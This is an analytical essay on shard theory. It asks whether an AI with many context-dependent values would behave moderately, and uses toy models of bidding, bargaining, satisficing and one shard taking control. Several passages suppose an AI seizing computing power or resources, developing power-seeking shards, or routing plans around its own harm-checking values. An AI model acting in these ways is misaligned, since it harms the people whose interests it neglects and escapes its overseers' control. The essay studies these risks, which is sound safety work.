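### Taking turns and meeting halfway

An agent with a 57% chance of eating the doughnut eats all of it on about 57 visits in a hundred and none of it on the others. Over many visits this works as a compromise, because both shards get a fair part of what they favour, but on any one visit one shard gets everything.

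This hardly matters for doughnuts, because there will be more visits, but it matters much more for a decision that an agent makes only once and cannot undo. If an AI had a single opportunity to seize a large amount of computing power, and shards opposed to doing so held 43% of the total bid, a proportional lottery would still give a 57% chance of the extreme outcome, rather than leading the AI to seize 57% as much.

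A compromise requires a plan that both shards support to some extent. Suppose the agent could eat half the doughnut, and that each shard rates every plan between 0 and 1. The doughnut-shard rates eating the whole doughnut 1, eating half 0.7 and eating none 0. The thinness-shard rates the same plans 0, 0.6 and 1. The planner multiplies each rating by the strength of the shard's bid, adds the results for each plan, and picks the plan with the highest total.

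With bids of 16 and 12, eating the whole doughnut scores 16, eating none scores 12, and eating half scores 11.2 + 7.2 = 18.4, so the agent always eats half. With bids of 50 and 10, eating the whole doughnut scores 50 and eating half scores only 41, so the agent eats the whole doughnut. The moderate plan wins only if the bids are fairly close and both shards rate it well. If each shard had rated half a doughnut at 0.5, eating half would have lost even with bids of 16 and 12.

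Having more shards does not necessarily make an agent more moderate. Suppose an agent has ten shards of equal weight, and six of them favour something sweet, for slightly different reasons, whenever food is available. If the planner follows whichever side has more support, those six will win every such decision and the other four will have no effect on it. The second premise is still true as worded, because no single shard is in control, but the agent behaves as if it had one value. Training could easily produce blocs like this, because the features that accompany a reward tend to gain strength together.

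The premise's claim that no shard controls behaviour in every context is fairly safe for an agent like Baker's. In a room with only a mirror, the thinness-shard outbids the doughnut-shard by 10 to 1, and leaving doughnuts alone becomes by far the more likely choice under every rule in the table. The premise's other claim, that the active shards *jointly* set the agent's behaviour, is much less secure. It is false if the strongest bid always wins, as it may in the lamprey, and true only in a weak sense if the losing shard's share is 2%.

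### Finding the rule by experiment

There is little evidence about which rule real networks follow. In the maze network, Mini and colleagues combined their cheese and corner edits without losing the effect of either, roughly as one would expect if the two influences are added together. But that result doesn't show what happens when two strong influences favour incompatible moves.

Baker proposes studying the question in a simple grid of rooms, each containing a doughnut, a mirror or nothing. The agent would receive a reward of 1 for eating a doughnut and a penalty of 10 several steps later. If it ate within four steps of seeing itself in a mirror, it would get no immediate reward. Passing up a room with a doughnut might earn 0.5, which should help a thinness-shard form.

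This scheme seems unlikely to produce the doughnut-shard. A learner that connects the penalty with eating doughnuts will learn that the penalty outweighs the reward, and will avoid them. If rewards and penalties count for 10% less with each step of delay, the penalty would have to arrive about 22 steps late to count only as much as the immediate reward. Baker admits to knowing little about reinforcement learning, and says that a better experiment would start from a reward scheme that reliably produces a chosen pair of shards. Researchers could then watch how the bids combine and how training changes them.

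Even with the right shards, watching an agent in one kind of room would not be enough to identify the rule that turns its bids into actions. In the room with two doughnuts and a mirror, an agent that multiplies its bids and chooses in proportion will eat 83% of the time, and so will an agent that adds its bids and applies softmax at a temperature of 2.5. In a room with one doughnut and no mirror, the first agent eats 91% of the time and the second 97%, so a few thousand visits would easily distinguish them. This would be harder in a real network, where nobody knows the numbers in the table beforehand and researchers would have to estimate both the bids and the rule from the same behaviour.

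### What bargaining would require

Shard theorists often describe shards as negotiating. If shards do negotiate, the outcome could be quite different from anything in the tables above, because negotiating parties can look for plans that benefit them all. In a loose sense, two people pushing on opposite sides of a door are negotiating over where it ends up. Game theorists use a stricter idea of bargaining, which requires parties with preferences over the possible outcomes, a fallback for each party if the talks fail, and the ability to make agreements and keep them.

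The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known solution to such a problem in 1950. Let *u₁* and *u₂* be the utilities that two parties would get from a possible agreement, and *d₁* and *d₂* the utilities of their fallbacks. Among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than its fallback, Nash's solution is the one that maximizes the product of their gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

This solution suits an agent with many values for two reasons. It stays the same when one party's utility is measured in different units, so the agent doesn't need to put a liking for doughnuts and a liking for thinness on a common scale. And because the product of the gains is zero whenever either party gains nothing, the solution always gives both parties some gain if an agreement exists that would benefit both. A weighted sum of bids can leave one party with nothing, as happened to the thinness-shard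 at 50 to 10.

But the solution depends heavily on the fallbacks. Suppose the doughnut-shard's utility is the fraction of visits on which the agent eats, and the thinness-shard's is the fraction on which the agent sees a doughnut and leaves it. Without an agreement, the agent wastes many visits undecided, and the fallbacks are 0.2 for the doughnut-shard and 0.5 for the thinness-shard. If the agent agrees to eat on a fraction *x* of its visits, the product of the gains is (x − 0.2) × (0.5 − x). This is highest at x = 0.35, so the agent eats on about a third of its visits. If the fallbacks are swapped, x is 0.65. The bids of 16 and 12 affect the result only to the extent that they help determine the fallbacks.

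A shard's fallback is hard to identify, because a shard cannot leave the agent the way a buyer can leave a shop. In *Shard Theory*, Udell notes that shards can affect things only through their connections with one another, the agent's movements, and the training loop in which the agent learns by predicting its observations. A shard that withheld its bid would lose the decision.

Perhaps the fallback is whatever ordinary bidding would produce. Under the proportional lottery, the agent eats on 57% of its visits, which gives the doughnut-shard 0.57 and the thinness-shard 0.43. These add up to 1, as does every possible agreement in this example, so neither shard can gain unless the other loses. An agreement could help only if bidding wasted something, as dithering at the door does, or if the shards had different priorities on different days. The doughnut-shard might bid hardest when the doughnuts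 are fresh, and the thinness-shard just before a trip to the beach. Both would then do better by giving way on the days that matter less to them.

Alternatively, each shard's fallback might be what it could get by obstructing the others. The shards best at obstruction would then have the best fallbacks, and Nash's solution would favour them. There is no particular reason to expect those shards to be the values people would most like an AI to have.

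Agreements between shards are also hard to keep, because each shard is active only in some contexts. Suppose the two shards settle on one doughnut a week, on Saturday. On Sunday the agent walks into a room with a doughnut and no mirror, so the doughnut-shard bids 10 and the shard that would have to object bids only 1. A shard may also have had no part in an agreement because it was inactive when the others reached it.

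Baker leaves open whether shards have commitment devices, ways of binding themselves in advance. He thinks people certainly do, but that present reinforcement-learning agents may not be advanced enough. Pope's example of hiding the Oreos shows how such a device might work, though it involves no agreement, since the Oreo-shard gets nothing in return. People also seem to enforce their resolutions by treating one lapse as a sign that many more will follow, which gives them a stronger reason to refuse a single doughnut. This requires memory and foresight, which a simple policy network may lack.

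Shards may also be less separate than the parties in a textbook bargaining problem. Baker suggests that they might have access to one another's plans, and Turner guesses that even the most advanced shards would share a single model of the world. This sharing should make bluffing difficult and agreement easier. It also makes it less natural to think of shards as several parties.

### Whether shards bargain at all

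Udell makes the fullest case that shards literally negotiate. He reasons that although small shards can be quite stupid, larger ones could be quite intelligent, because shards together make up most or all of the learned part of the brain. These larger shards would have rich models of the world and could anticipate what other shards will do. Their interactions would mix conflict with cooperation, and they would work around any small, reflex-like shard that got in the way. A wiki entry titled *Shard Theory* makes a similar claim about large neural networks in general. It suggests that negotiation among sophisticated shards might explain why people act against their better judgement and why moral reflection sometimes changes their values.

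In one of Udell's examples, a student turns down an offer from a top law school. The money from a legal career would serve many of the student's goals, but the student has noticed an egotistical streak and expects that working in a prestigious firm would strengthen it. On Udell's account, the other shards use their combined influence to keep the egotistical shard from growing while they still can. Another example is someone who alternates between binge drinking and avoiding bars. A coalition of shards keeps the drinking-shard inactive by making the person avoid anything to do with alcohol, until a drink appears and the drinking-shard takes over.

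Neither example meets the strict definition of bargaining, because the egotistical shard and the drinking-shard don't agree to anything or receive anything. The other shards outbid them in advance, which simple bidding can explain if some of the shards respond to predictions about the future.

Udell's account of moral reflection comes much closer to describing a real agreement among shards. Shards that are good at negotiating might look for a common policy that each will follow whenever active. The policy would have to satisfy each capable shard only in the contexts that concern it, and all of them would gain from the agreement. Udell compares this to the way philosophers test a moral theory against their intuitions about particular cases. But the comparison does not show that shards negotiate in this way, because a person could also revise a moral theory out of a single wish to be consistent.

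A commenter on Udell's overview raises this kind of objection. Several shards that cannot think strategically on their own might become a capable planner when they are active together. One might contribute part of a world model, acquired when the person learned to crawl as a baby, and another might contribute an ability to search that began as hunting for the right word. Reward would then strengthen the habit of using them together. Such an agent would turn down the law school and refuse heroin without any negotiation between shards, because nearly any agent that plans ahead has reason to protect its current goals. The objection seems right, so Udell's best-known examples cannot settle whether shards bargain.

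Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan*, thinks it highly likely, given how people work, that important forces other than competition and negotiation between shards also shape how values form. Another sceptic doubts that any sophisticated game theory goes on between shards in the brain, though he finds the idea interesting and testable.

A more basic complaint is that the theory does not explain how simple rules, such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it", become rational parties with beliefs and desires that negotiate with one another. AI researchers already faced the problem of how a collection of crude rules could turn into a rational agent, and the critic who made this complaint argues that shard theory has only moved the problem inside the agent's head. Turner replied that the gap between simple rules and negotiating parties is somewhat smaller than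 this suggests but still substantial. In 2022 the founders estimated that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one, which suggests that most shards are too simple to negotiate.

An experiment could in principle distinguish bargaining from simple bidding. If two shards had an agreement, one should sometimes give way even when it has the stronger bid, and should stop doing so once the other breaks the agreement. In Baker's grid, the agent might avoid doughnuts in rooms without mirrors, provided that it can eat them freely in some rooms with mirrors. If researchers then suppressed the doughnut-shard in the rooms with mirrors, the agent should stop avoiding doughnuts in the other rooms. Simple bidding predicts no such connection between the rooms. Nobody seems to have run such a test.

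For now, it is safer to assume that the shards in present networks only bid. Bidding may leave weak values with little or no chance of prevailing. Bargaining would protect them better, but only if their shards could foresee a plan's consequences and hold other shards to an agreement. Shards with those abilities could also do things that the moderation argument does not account for, such as keeping a rival permanently inactive or agreeing permanently on a single goal.

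## Whether many values lead to satisficing

The third premise of the moderation argument is that an agent with many values satisfices, meaning that it settles for results that are good enough by several of those values. The first two premises do not imply this. An agent could have dozens of context-dependent shards that share control and still choose the most drastic plan available because that plan has the most support among them.

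"Satisficing" originally meant something narrower than moderate behaviour, though people often use the word for anything that looks moderate. Several kinds of agent that don't satisfice in the original sense can behave moderately in one situation and very immoderately in the next.

### Simon's house seller

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a 1955 paper by the economist Herbert Simon, describes someone selling a house who considers any price of $15,000 or more satisfactory. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. If the offers are going to be $14,000, $16,000 and $25,000, in that order, the seller refuses $14,000, accepts $16,000 and never receives the $25,000 offer.

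Simon defined the idea more generally in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). A satisficer has an aspiration level, which is a standard for how good an option it should find. It searches until it finds an option that meets this standard, then chooses it. It doesn't need to know what else is available or estimate whether further searching would be worthwhile. This can greatly shorten the search. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves from a position in the middle of a chess game could go in about 10²⁴ ways. When he looked only for a clearly winning line, he had to examine fewer than 100.

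Simon also considered people with several values that have no common measure, such as someone who compares jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige. If *Vᵢ* is how well a job does by value *i*, and *kᵢ* is the least that the person will accept, the job is satisfactory when

Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i

This rule needs no weights. Each value can block a job by itself, so a high salary cannot make up for an unbearable climate. If shards worked like this, premise 3 would be well supported. But Simon proposed the rule as a plausible simplification and did not derive it from the fact that people have several values. He noted that theorists usually handle the same choice by imposing a single ranking on all the combinations, and an agent with such a ranking can maximize.

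Simon himself attributed satisficing to people's limited knowledge and limited ability to calculate. In the 1930s he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The two managers seemed to agree on their objectives, but they argued constantly over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to the textbooks, they should have shifted money from one to the other until the last dollar spent on each did equal good, but nobody could measure how much good a dollar did.

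A more capable agent might be able to make that calculation, so Simon's explanation gives some reason to expect less satisficing as agents improve. Even a very capable agent will have to stop searching before it has examined every possible plan, but the standard at which it stops may rise. Simon held that aspirations go up when good options are easy to find and down when they are scarce, and an advanced AI would presumably find good options easily. He also suggested that, in the long run, choosing by such adjustable standards might be equivalent to choosing optimally once the effort of searching is taken into account.

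Most people have many values and are not fanatics. But people also get full, get tired, and live among others who stop them from going too far. This would explain much of their moderation even if each person had only one value.

Satisficing also does not guarantee a moderate plan. The rule determines when the search for a plan stops, but does not limit the plan's effects on the rest of the world. An AI that needs only a thousand paperclips to meet its goal might build another AI that makes as many as possible, if that is the first adequate plan it finds.

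### Lookalikes

The agent in Baker's kitchen ate half a doughnut because that plan had the highest weighted total. It would have switched to any plan that scored slightly higher, so it was maximizing rather than satisficing. Maximizing a weighted sum produces a compromise only when the weights and ratings happen to favour one.

Searching only a few options also differs from satisficing. Suppose a seller always waits for two offers and takes the higher one. If the offers are $14,000 and $16,000, this seller and Simon's both accept $16,000. If they are $13,000 and $14,000, this seller accepts $14,000 while Simon's holds out for more. Likewise, an AI that considers three plans and picks the highest-rated is maximizing over a short list, and it will choose a drastic plan if that plan has the highest rating.

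Satisficing is easy to confuse with diminishing returns. A seller may care less about each additional thousand dollars than about the one before, but will still prefer $25,000 to $16,000 if offered both. Simon thought a simple division into satisfactory and unsatisfactory could serve as an approximation when returns diminish steeply. The approximation is good when getting more would take a lot of effort or resources, but poor when an agent has spare resources and no better use for them.

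Diminishing returns discourage gambling. An agent whose utility is the square root of what it gets will prefer a certain 50 units to an even chance of 100 or nothing, because √50 is about 7.1 and half of √100 is 5. This kind of moderation could matter a great deal if the drastic plan is risky, but the agent will still take all 100 units if it can get them safely.

An agent that accepts "good enough" options is not necessarily a satisficer either, as Simon's house seller again illustrates. Suppose that one offer arrives each day for three days, that every price between $10,000 and $30,000 is equally likely, and that the seller must accept the last offer. Waiting for the last day brings $20,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above $20,000. Following this rule over the last two days brings $22,500 on average, so on the first day the seller should refuse anything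 less. The seller accepts the first offer that passes that day's threshold, yet is maximizing the expected price. With more days, the first day's threshold would be higher.

### Values that nobody maximizes

Turner's argument about non-robust values seems to avoid these problems. If values are not things an agent maximizes, it may not matter whether it satisfices in Simon's sense.

Maximizing requires a quantity to maximize, and the thousands of small rules in Turner's candy-shard may not define one or even rank their own outputs. Turner therefore calls "maximize my candy-value", taken literally, a type error. Someone could search for the input that activates the candy-shard most strongly, but they would probably find a bizarre stimulus that had little to do with candy.

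Pope made a similar point on AXRP. People have learned internal scores for how well things are going, but they do not want brain surgery that would convince them everything is going extremely well. Pope also warned against drawing strong conclusions from the mathematics of maximization. Researchers can sometimes replace a neural network with an optimizer that minimizes an explicit "energy function" and produces identical outputs, but that function is no more informative about the network's preferences than the original weights were.

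This seems right. If we can describe almost any system as maximizing something, the description does not show that the system is dangerous. But an agent that has no internal score to maximize is not necessarily moderate. Turner grants that people usually say "maximize my values" to mean doing as well as possible by what they care about, and in that sense the phrase is not a mistake. An AI that covered the world in diamonds would be maximizing in that sense.

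### The optimizer's curse and the two children

Turner's argument works better as an answer to the optimizer's curse, which can appear even in a very small search. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options, all worth zero. If the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three is 0.85 on average, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 and gets zero. The effect weakens when the true values are further apart, because an option that is much better than the others will usually have the highest estimate anyway. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this weakening in a correction to their figures.

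Their remedy is to treat high estimates with suspicion. Suppose that the true values of the options vary around an average *m* with variance τ², and that the errors have variance σ². When both follow the usual bell curve, the best estimate of an option's value is

m + (estimate − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the two variances are equal, an option that appears to be 3 points above average is probably about 1.5 above it. But this correction is only as accurate as the agent's estimate of its own errors, and a search through an enormous number of plans will tend to find the ones for which that estimate is most wrong.

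Turner replies that the curse can be mild or severe. A researcher who feels grumpy while thinking about the best of three possible projects for next month may pick the second best, which is not a disaster. Disaster becomes likely when something actively looks for the errors, as the child who cares about his mother's judgement has reason to do. Turner calls this child the evaluation-child, and the one who cares about working hard the value-child.

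To make the evaluation-child work hard, his mother would have to correctly judge every plan he could imagine, which gets harder as he gets cleverer. If she would think better of his behaviour because she finds the gym teacher attractive, he can exploit that. The value-child's values, by contrast, needn't be exactly what she had in mind. If he cares slightly more about grades, he will practise exam technique, and if he cares slightly more about learning, he may forget a quiz because he is reading about physics. Either way, he will probably do well at school.

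A reflective agent can avoid the worst of the curse because its values also influence what it chooses to consider next. Turner's diamond-making AI, for example, could spend its time simulating hostile superintelligences, one of which might trick it into believing that some useless plan would produce a vast number of diamonds. The AI can predict that simulating them would lead to few actual diamonds, so it works on better ways to make diamonds instead and never examines the plan that would have fooled it.

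One might object that becoming smarter largely means considering more options, which would bring the curse back. Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds will not choose to become "smarter" in a way that it expects would delude it. Another critic pointed out that people, who are supposedly made of shards, regularly talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies. An AI as competent as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, with as many chances to go wrong. Turner replied that most of the human cases involve other people trying to persuade the victim, but conceded that dangerous thoughts might be more common than Turner had assumed.

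### A planner that accepts improvements

Turner sketched in pseudocode how an agent like the value-child might plan, while warning that the sketch leaves a lot out. The agent makes diamonds, and it plans as follows:

1. It starts with the plan of doing nothing, predicts the consequences, and has its diamond-shard rate them.
2. Its world model proposes five modifications to the plan.
3. It adopts a modification if the diamond-shard rates the predicted consequences more highly than those of the current plan.
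4. It repeats this until it can find no further improvement, and then carries out the plan, which may itself include another kind of search.

This agent never compares all possible plans, so it is much less likely than an exhaustive search to find a plan that exploits a flaw in its ratings. But it isn't a satisficer, because no rating is high enough to make it stop. If each modification adds another diamond factory, the agent will keep adding factories until it can't think of another modification. The diamond-shard also produces a number that the planner tries to increase, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a value contains nothing to maximize.

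Such a planner stays moderate mainly because of the kind of modification that occurs to it. On AXRP, Pope described this as one of the two ways people have values. Someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that would also get her out by throwing her body clear. A model trained on a lot of human writing might have similar habits, which could rule out many terrible plans before any shard had to bid against them.

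These habits offer less protection as the agent considers more proposals. Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 is drastic, and that drastic proposals always get the highest rating. An agent that considers five proposals has about a 0.05% chance of finding a drastic one. The chance rises to about 5% with 500 proposals and 63% with 10,000. Further training could also make drastic proposals more common if it rewarded them.

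None of this depends on how many shards the agent has. Turner's sketch contains only one, so an agent with a single value could search in this cautious way. An agent with fifty values could still rate every plan it can generate and choose the one with the highest total. Turner's case therefore gives a reason to care about how an agent searches, but little support for the idea that having many values makes it moderate.

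### Dividing one unit of resources

A small example shows what the number of values does affect. An agent has one unit of some resource, such as land or computing power, to divide between shard A, which has a weight of 0.6, and shard B, which has a weight of 0.4. Let *x* be the amount that goes to A.

If each shard's utility is the amount it gets, the weighted sum is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), or 0.4 + 0.2x. This is largest at x = 1, so the agent gives everything to A, just as it would if A were its only shard.

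If each utility is the square root of the amount, the agent maximizes 0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x). The sum is largest when giving A slightly more adds as much to the first term as it subtracts from the second, which happens when x/(1 − x) = (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25. A then gets about 0.69 and B about 0.31.

The agent might instead use a weighted form of Nash's bargaining solution, with linear utilities and fallbacks of zero. It then maximizes x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4, so each value's share equals its weight.

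Finally, suppose the agent satisfices, and that A needs 0.3 of the resource and B needs 0.2. If the agent starts from doing nothing and stops as soon as it has met both needs, it uses half of the resource.

| How the agent chooses | A gets | B gets | Unspent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, linear utilities | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, square-root utilities | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Weighted Nash product | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
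| Satisficing | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The three maximizing agents treat A and B very differently, but they all spend the whole unit. With a hundred shards, each share would be smaller, but the agent would still spend the whole unit. As long as some shard always benefits from a little more, the agent can improve any plan that leaves something unspent by giving that shard the remainder.

Suppose that people also care about a third thing, C, which needs some of the same land, and that no shard in the agent values it. None of the maximizers leaves any land for C. The satisficer does, but only by accident. An equally satisfactory plan might give 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, leaving none for C, and the satisficer would choose that plan if it thought of it first.

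More values can even make a satisficer more demanding. Ten shards that each need 0.2 units require two units in total, and the agent has only one. Simon described two responses to a search that finds nothing satisfactory, lowering one's standards and looking for more options, and associated the second with more persistent organisms. A persistent AI could well respond by seeking more land.

Dividing the resource still benefits the values that get a share. Udell hopes that human values will hold some influence in an AI that also has many alien ones, and in the example that influence depends heavily on the rule. If the human values have a weight of 0.1 and the alien values 0.9, the human values get a tenth of the resource under the Nash product, about 1.2% under the square-root sum, and nothing under the linear sum.

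### The value that no shard holds

What happens to C is an example of a more general result. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about *L* attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only a smaller number, *J*, of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum below which it cannot fall.

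They proved that if the robot's optimization settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. This is because if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, so the optimization would not have settled yet.

This proof holds whether J is 1 or 50. If an agent fits the model's other assumptions and its shards jointly cover 50 of the 51 things that people care about, it will still drive the remaining one to its minimum.

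An attribute's minimum might be tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the person's losses have no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad for the person. If so, however bad an outcome one names, the robot will eventually produce one at least as bad, provided that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough.

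Pope offered diminishing returns as a reason to expect moderation, and in the agent's values they might spread resources among its shards. In human values, however, they make it more harmful for the agent to leave something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, given some technical assumptions, the condition about pushing the world too far holds when people care less and less about each attribute as they get more of it. A person with such values gains little when the robot further improves things that are already plentiful, and loses more and more as the neglected ones run out.

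Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best possible result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system maximizes only revenue and engagement, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, the total rose at first and then fell, so the system would have looked successful in a short trial.

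The result might not apply to a real agent made of shards, because such an agent might break one of the assumptions. The result assumes that the robot keeps optimizing a fixed objective forever, and that its score always rises with more of anything the objective mentions. A satisficer would stop once its score was good enough. The result also assumes that the attributes compete for the same resources, but many things that people value occur together. For example, a shard that cares about clean rivers will protect most of the fish, even if no shard cares about fish.

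Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two solutions. First, the robot could leave every missing attribute unchanged, so that any gain in its score is also a gain for the person. They admit that this is difficult when the list of missing attributes is long and unknown. Second, the person could revise the objective at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most relative to the resources they require. This guarantees improvement for a while, if the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than the person can react.

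Shards that take turns are a little like an objective that someone keeps revising. An agent that has neglected its batteries might enter a state that activates its battery-shard, much as hunger activates an interest in food. This could keep it from depleting anything that one of its shards values. But the person in the model knows about all L attributes and can add a neglected one to the list, while an agent can switch only among the values it already has.

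Having many values may still help by making it less likely that something important is missing. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) starts from the view that nobody can specify an AI's objective completely and correctly. Training that instils values through varied experience might cover things that no designer would think to write down. But the training would have to be very thorough. If people care about 50 separate things and training has a 95% chance of instilling each, independently of the others, the chance that it instils all 50 is only about 8%.

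### When a shard can block a plan

Having many values restrains an agent if one of its shards bids against plans that harm others and that bid can stop a plan. Whether it can depends on how the agent combines bids.

The linear agent gives the whole unit to A, for a total of 0.6. Leaving 0.3 for C would reduce the total to 0.42. If the agent also has a harm-shard that bids against taking everything, it spares C when that bid is stronger than 0.18. If the agent becomes more capable and has ten units to divide, taking everything is worth 6 and leaving the same fraction for C is worth 4.2, so the bid has to be stronger than 1.8. A bid that was strong enough when the agent was weak can fail when the agent is more capable, unless it grows with the amount at stake.

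Under Simon's rule for choosing a job, a plan that fell below the harm-shard's minimum would be unacceptable however much it offered the other shards. This is the only arrangement in which adding values reliably makes an agent more cautious. If each shard independently blocks a fifth of all plans, ten shards leave about 11% acceptable, and fifty leave about one in 70,000.

An agent that blocks so many plans would hardly ever do anything, so such vetoes might not last through training. Training usually rewards an agent for completing tasks. A shard that often prevented this would reduce the agent's rewards, and training would tend to weaken that shard or narrow the contexts in which it is active. Vetoes that seldom stop the agent from completing tasks during training are the most likely to remain, and it may be hard to tell from the agent's behaviour how strong they are.

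A veto also works only if the harm-shard is active at the right time and recognizes the harm. An agent with several shards has a problem here that Turner's one-shard planner does not. The diamond-shard will not bid for a plan that fools the diamond-shard itself, because such a plan produces fewer diamonds, but it has no similar reason to avoid a plan that fools the harm-shard. If the harm-shard only inspects finished plans, the rest of the agent is in the same position as the evaluation-child with his mother, and benefits from any harm that the harm-shard fails to notice.

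The harm-shard is much safer if it is active while the agent is deciding what to think about, since it can then bid against looking for loopholes. People seem to head off such thoughts only some of the time. Someone who has resolved to drink less may never consider going to a bar, or may spend the afternoon looking for a reason to make an exception that evening.

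## Whether one shard could take control

Premise 4 of the moderation argument is that an agent will keep its many values, and keep sharing control among them, as it becomes more capable. One objection is that a single shard could gradually gain control of nearly everything the agent does. The agent would then behave almost as if it had one goal, and the first three premises would describe only an early stage of its training.

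This objection comes from within shard theory. One of the nine main claims Lawrence Chan listed in his late 2022 summary of the theory was "Agentic shards will seize power". According to this claim, shards that pursue a goal strategically in every context gain influence over time, while reflex-like shards lose it. Chan agreed that an agent made of shards would probably become more goal-directed, but was unsure whether this would look more like a power grab or a merging of shards.

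A shard could come to dominate in several ways, and some of them require no strategy at all.

### Being present when rewards arrive

Training strengthens the computations that ran before a reward, so a shard that is active in most rewarded episodes tends to gain the most. Turner relies on this in a story about training an AI to make diamonds. The AI plays chess, solves mazes and does other tasks, and at the end of each it gets to be near a diamond and is rewarded. It develops a diamond-shard, along with shards for playing games and for human approval. The diamond-shard gains strength in every episode, while the others do so only in some. Training also widens the range of contexts that activate the diamond-shard.

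Turner chose the rewards to have this effect. Developers who train a model on coding and tutoring do not make every task lead to the same object, as Turner did with diamonds. But having more resources and keeping options open help with almost any task, and in Turner's story a power-seeking shard forms for this reason. Pleasing whoever assigns the rewards could also help with almost any task. So the shard that gains the most may be one that nobody meant to instil.

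A small advantage could be enough for one shard to take control. A critic of the story pointed out that the people assigning rewards will make systematic mistakes. Suppose 5% of the rewards go to the AI for approaching convincing fakes. A shard that responds to anything that looks like a diamond gains from every reward, while a shard that responds only to real diamonds gains from 95% of them. If each reward adds 0.1 to a shard's score, the scores after 1,000 rewards are 100 and 95. If the two shards later disagree about a fake, softmax gives the first shard a 99.3% chance of prevailing. The chance would be only 51% if the agent followed each shard in proportion to its score.

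Turner and the critic disagreed about which of these pictures is more realistic, though neither offered any measurements. The critic expected a shard's weight to grow exponentially with how well it matched the rewards, while Turner had guessed that errors would matter roughly in proportion to how common they were. Turner accepted that exponential growth would leave a few shards, or perhaps only one, in control of far more situations. The critic later said the exponential rate wasn't obvious, but that long training on varied data might favour the best-matching shard anyway.

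### Avoiding a rival's contexts

A shard can also gain control more strategically, as in Pope's example of the person who hides the Oreos. The shards that favour fitness are active when the person decides what to buy and where to keep it. The Oreo-shard is inactive then, so it doesn't influence those decisions.

This advantage depends much more on when a shard is active than on how strong it is. The Oreo-shard might win nine times out of ten when there is an Oreo on the table, but have almost no effect on someone who never keeps Oreos in the house. Chan gives similar examples, such as a health-shard steering a person away from the sweet shop and a work-shard steering them away from video games.

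To do this, an agent must be able to predict which situations will activate which shards. Turner expects capable agents to learn this because they need it to predict their own experiences. Suppose someone wants pretzels only when they are near some. If they don't know how the sight of pretzels affects them, they will wrongly predict that they would walk past a bag on their way out of the house without eating any. If training corrects an AI's mistaken predictions of this kind, the AI should also learn how its own shards behave.

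The agent also needs some choice about which contexts it enters. In much of today's training, developers choose the tasks, so a model can't choose whether it gets a conversation about grief. It has more choice when it works on a long project and decides which files to open and whom to consult. Avoidance therefore seems a greater concern for agents that work independently for days, whether in training or in use.

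### Shards that stop earning rewards

A shard that never influences the agent's actions is never rewarded for them, so training doesn't strengthen it. In Chan's toy model of what happens next, each shard has one score, and the agent follows a shard's advice with a probability given by a softmax over the scores.

Suppose a work-shard and a games-shard start with equal scores. Each reinforcement adds 0.1 to the work-shard's score, and the games-shard's score never changes. After *n* reinforcements, the chance that the agent follows the work-shard is

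1 / (1 + exp(−0.1n))

This is 88% after 20 reinforcements and 99% after 50. By then the games-shard has lost almost all its influence, even though its score has not changed.

Something similar can happen by accident. Chan describes a simple learning agent that starts with low expectations of every path and always takes the one that looks best. Once one path brings some reward, it looks better than the rest. In an unchanging environment, the agent then follows that path forever and never learns whether another would have been better.

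The toy model probably exaggerates how fast this happens. In REINFORCE, the training method described at the beginning, steps get smaller as the rewarded action becomes more likely, so the gap between the two scores grows in proportion to the chance that the agent would have followed the games-shard instead. If the gap again grows by 0.1 at the first step, the work-shard's share is 79% after 20 reinforcements and 90% after 50, and it takes about 500 to reach 99%. Methods that compare each reward with what the agent usually gets should slow the process further, because a reward the agent always gets hardly changes anything.

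The outcome can also change if the games-shard still earns rewards in contexts of its own. Suppose these contexts make up a quarter of the rewarded episodes, and each reward again adds 0.1 to the score of the shard that earned it. After 100 episodes, the work-shard has gained 7.5 and the games-shard 2.5. What happens then depends on whether a shard has the same score everywhere or a separate score for each kind of context:

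| How scores work | Work-shard's share in most contexts | Work-shard's share in the games-shard's contexts |
|---|---|---|
| One score per shard | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Separate scores | 99.9% | 8% |

With one score per shard, the games-shard's rewards only delay the growth of the work-shard's share. The work-shard would have reached the same share after 50 episodes if the games-shard had earned nothing. To keep its own share, the games-shard would have to earn rewards as often as the work-shard does.

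With separate scores, each shard has nearly complete control in its own contexts. This version is closer to shard theory, which defines shards partly by the contexts that activate them, and it fits premise 2's claim that no single shard controls the agent everywhere. But the two shards rarely influence the same decision.

Separate scores also limit what avoidance can achieve. If the work-shard keeps the agent away from games from then on, the games-shard still has a 92% share whenever a game does appear. Like the drinking-shard in Udell's example, it rarely influences the agent but is as strong as ever.

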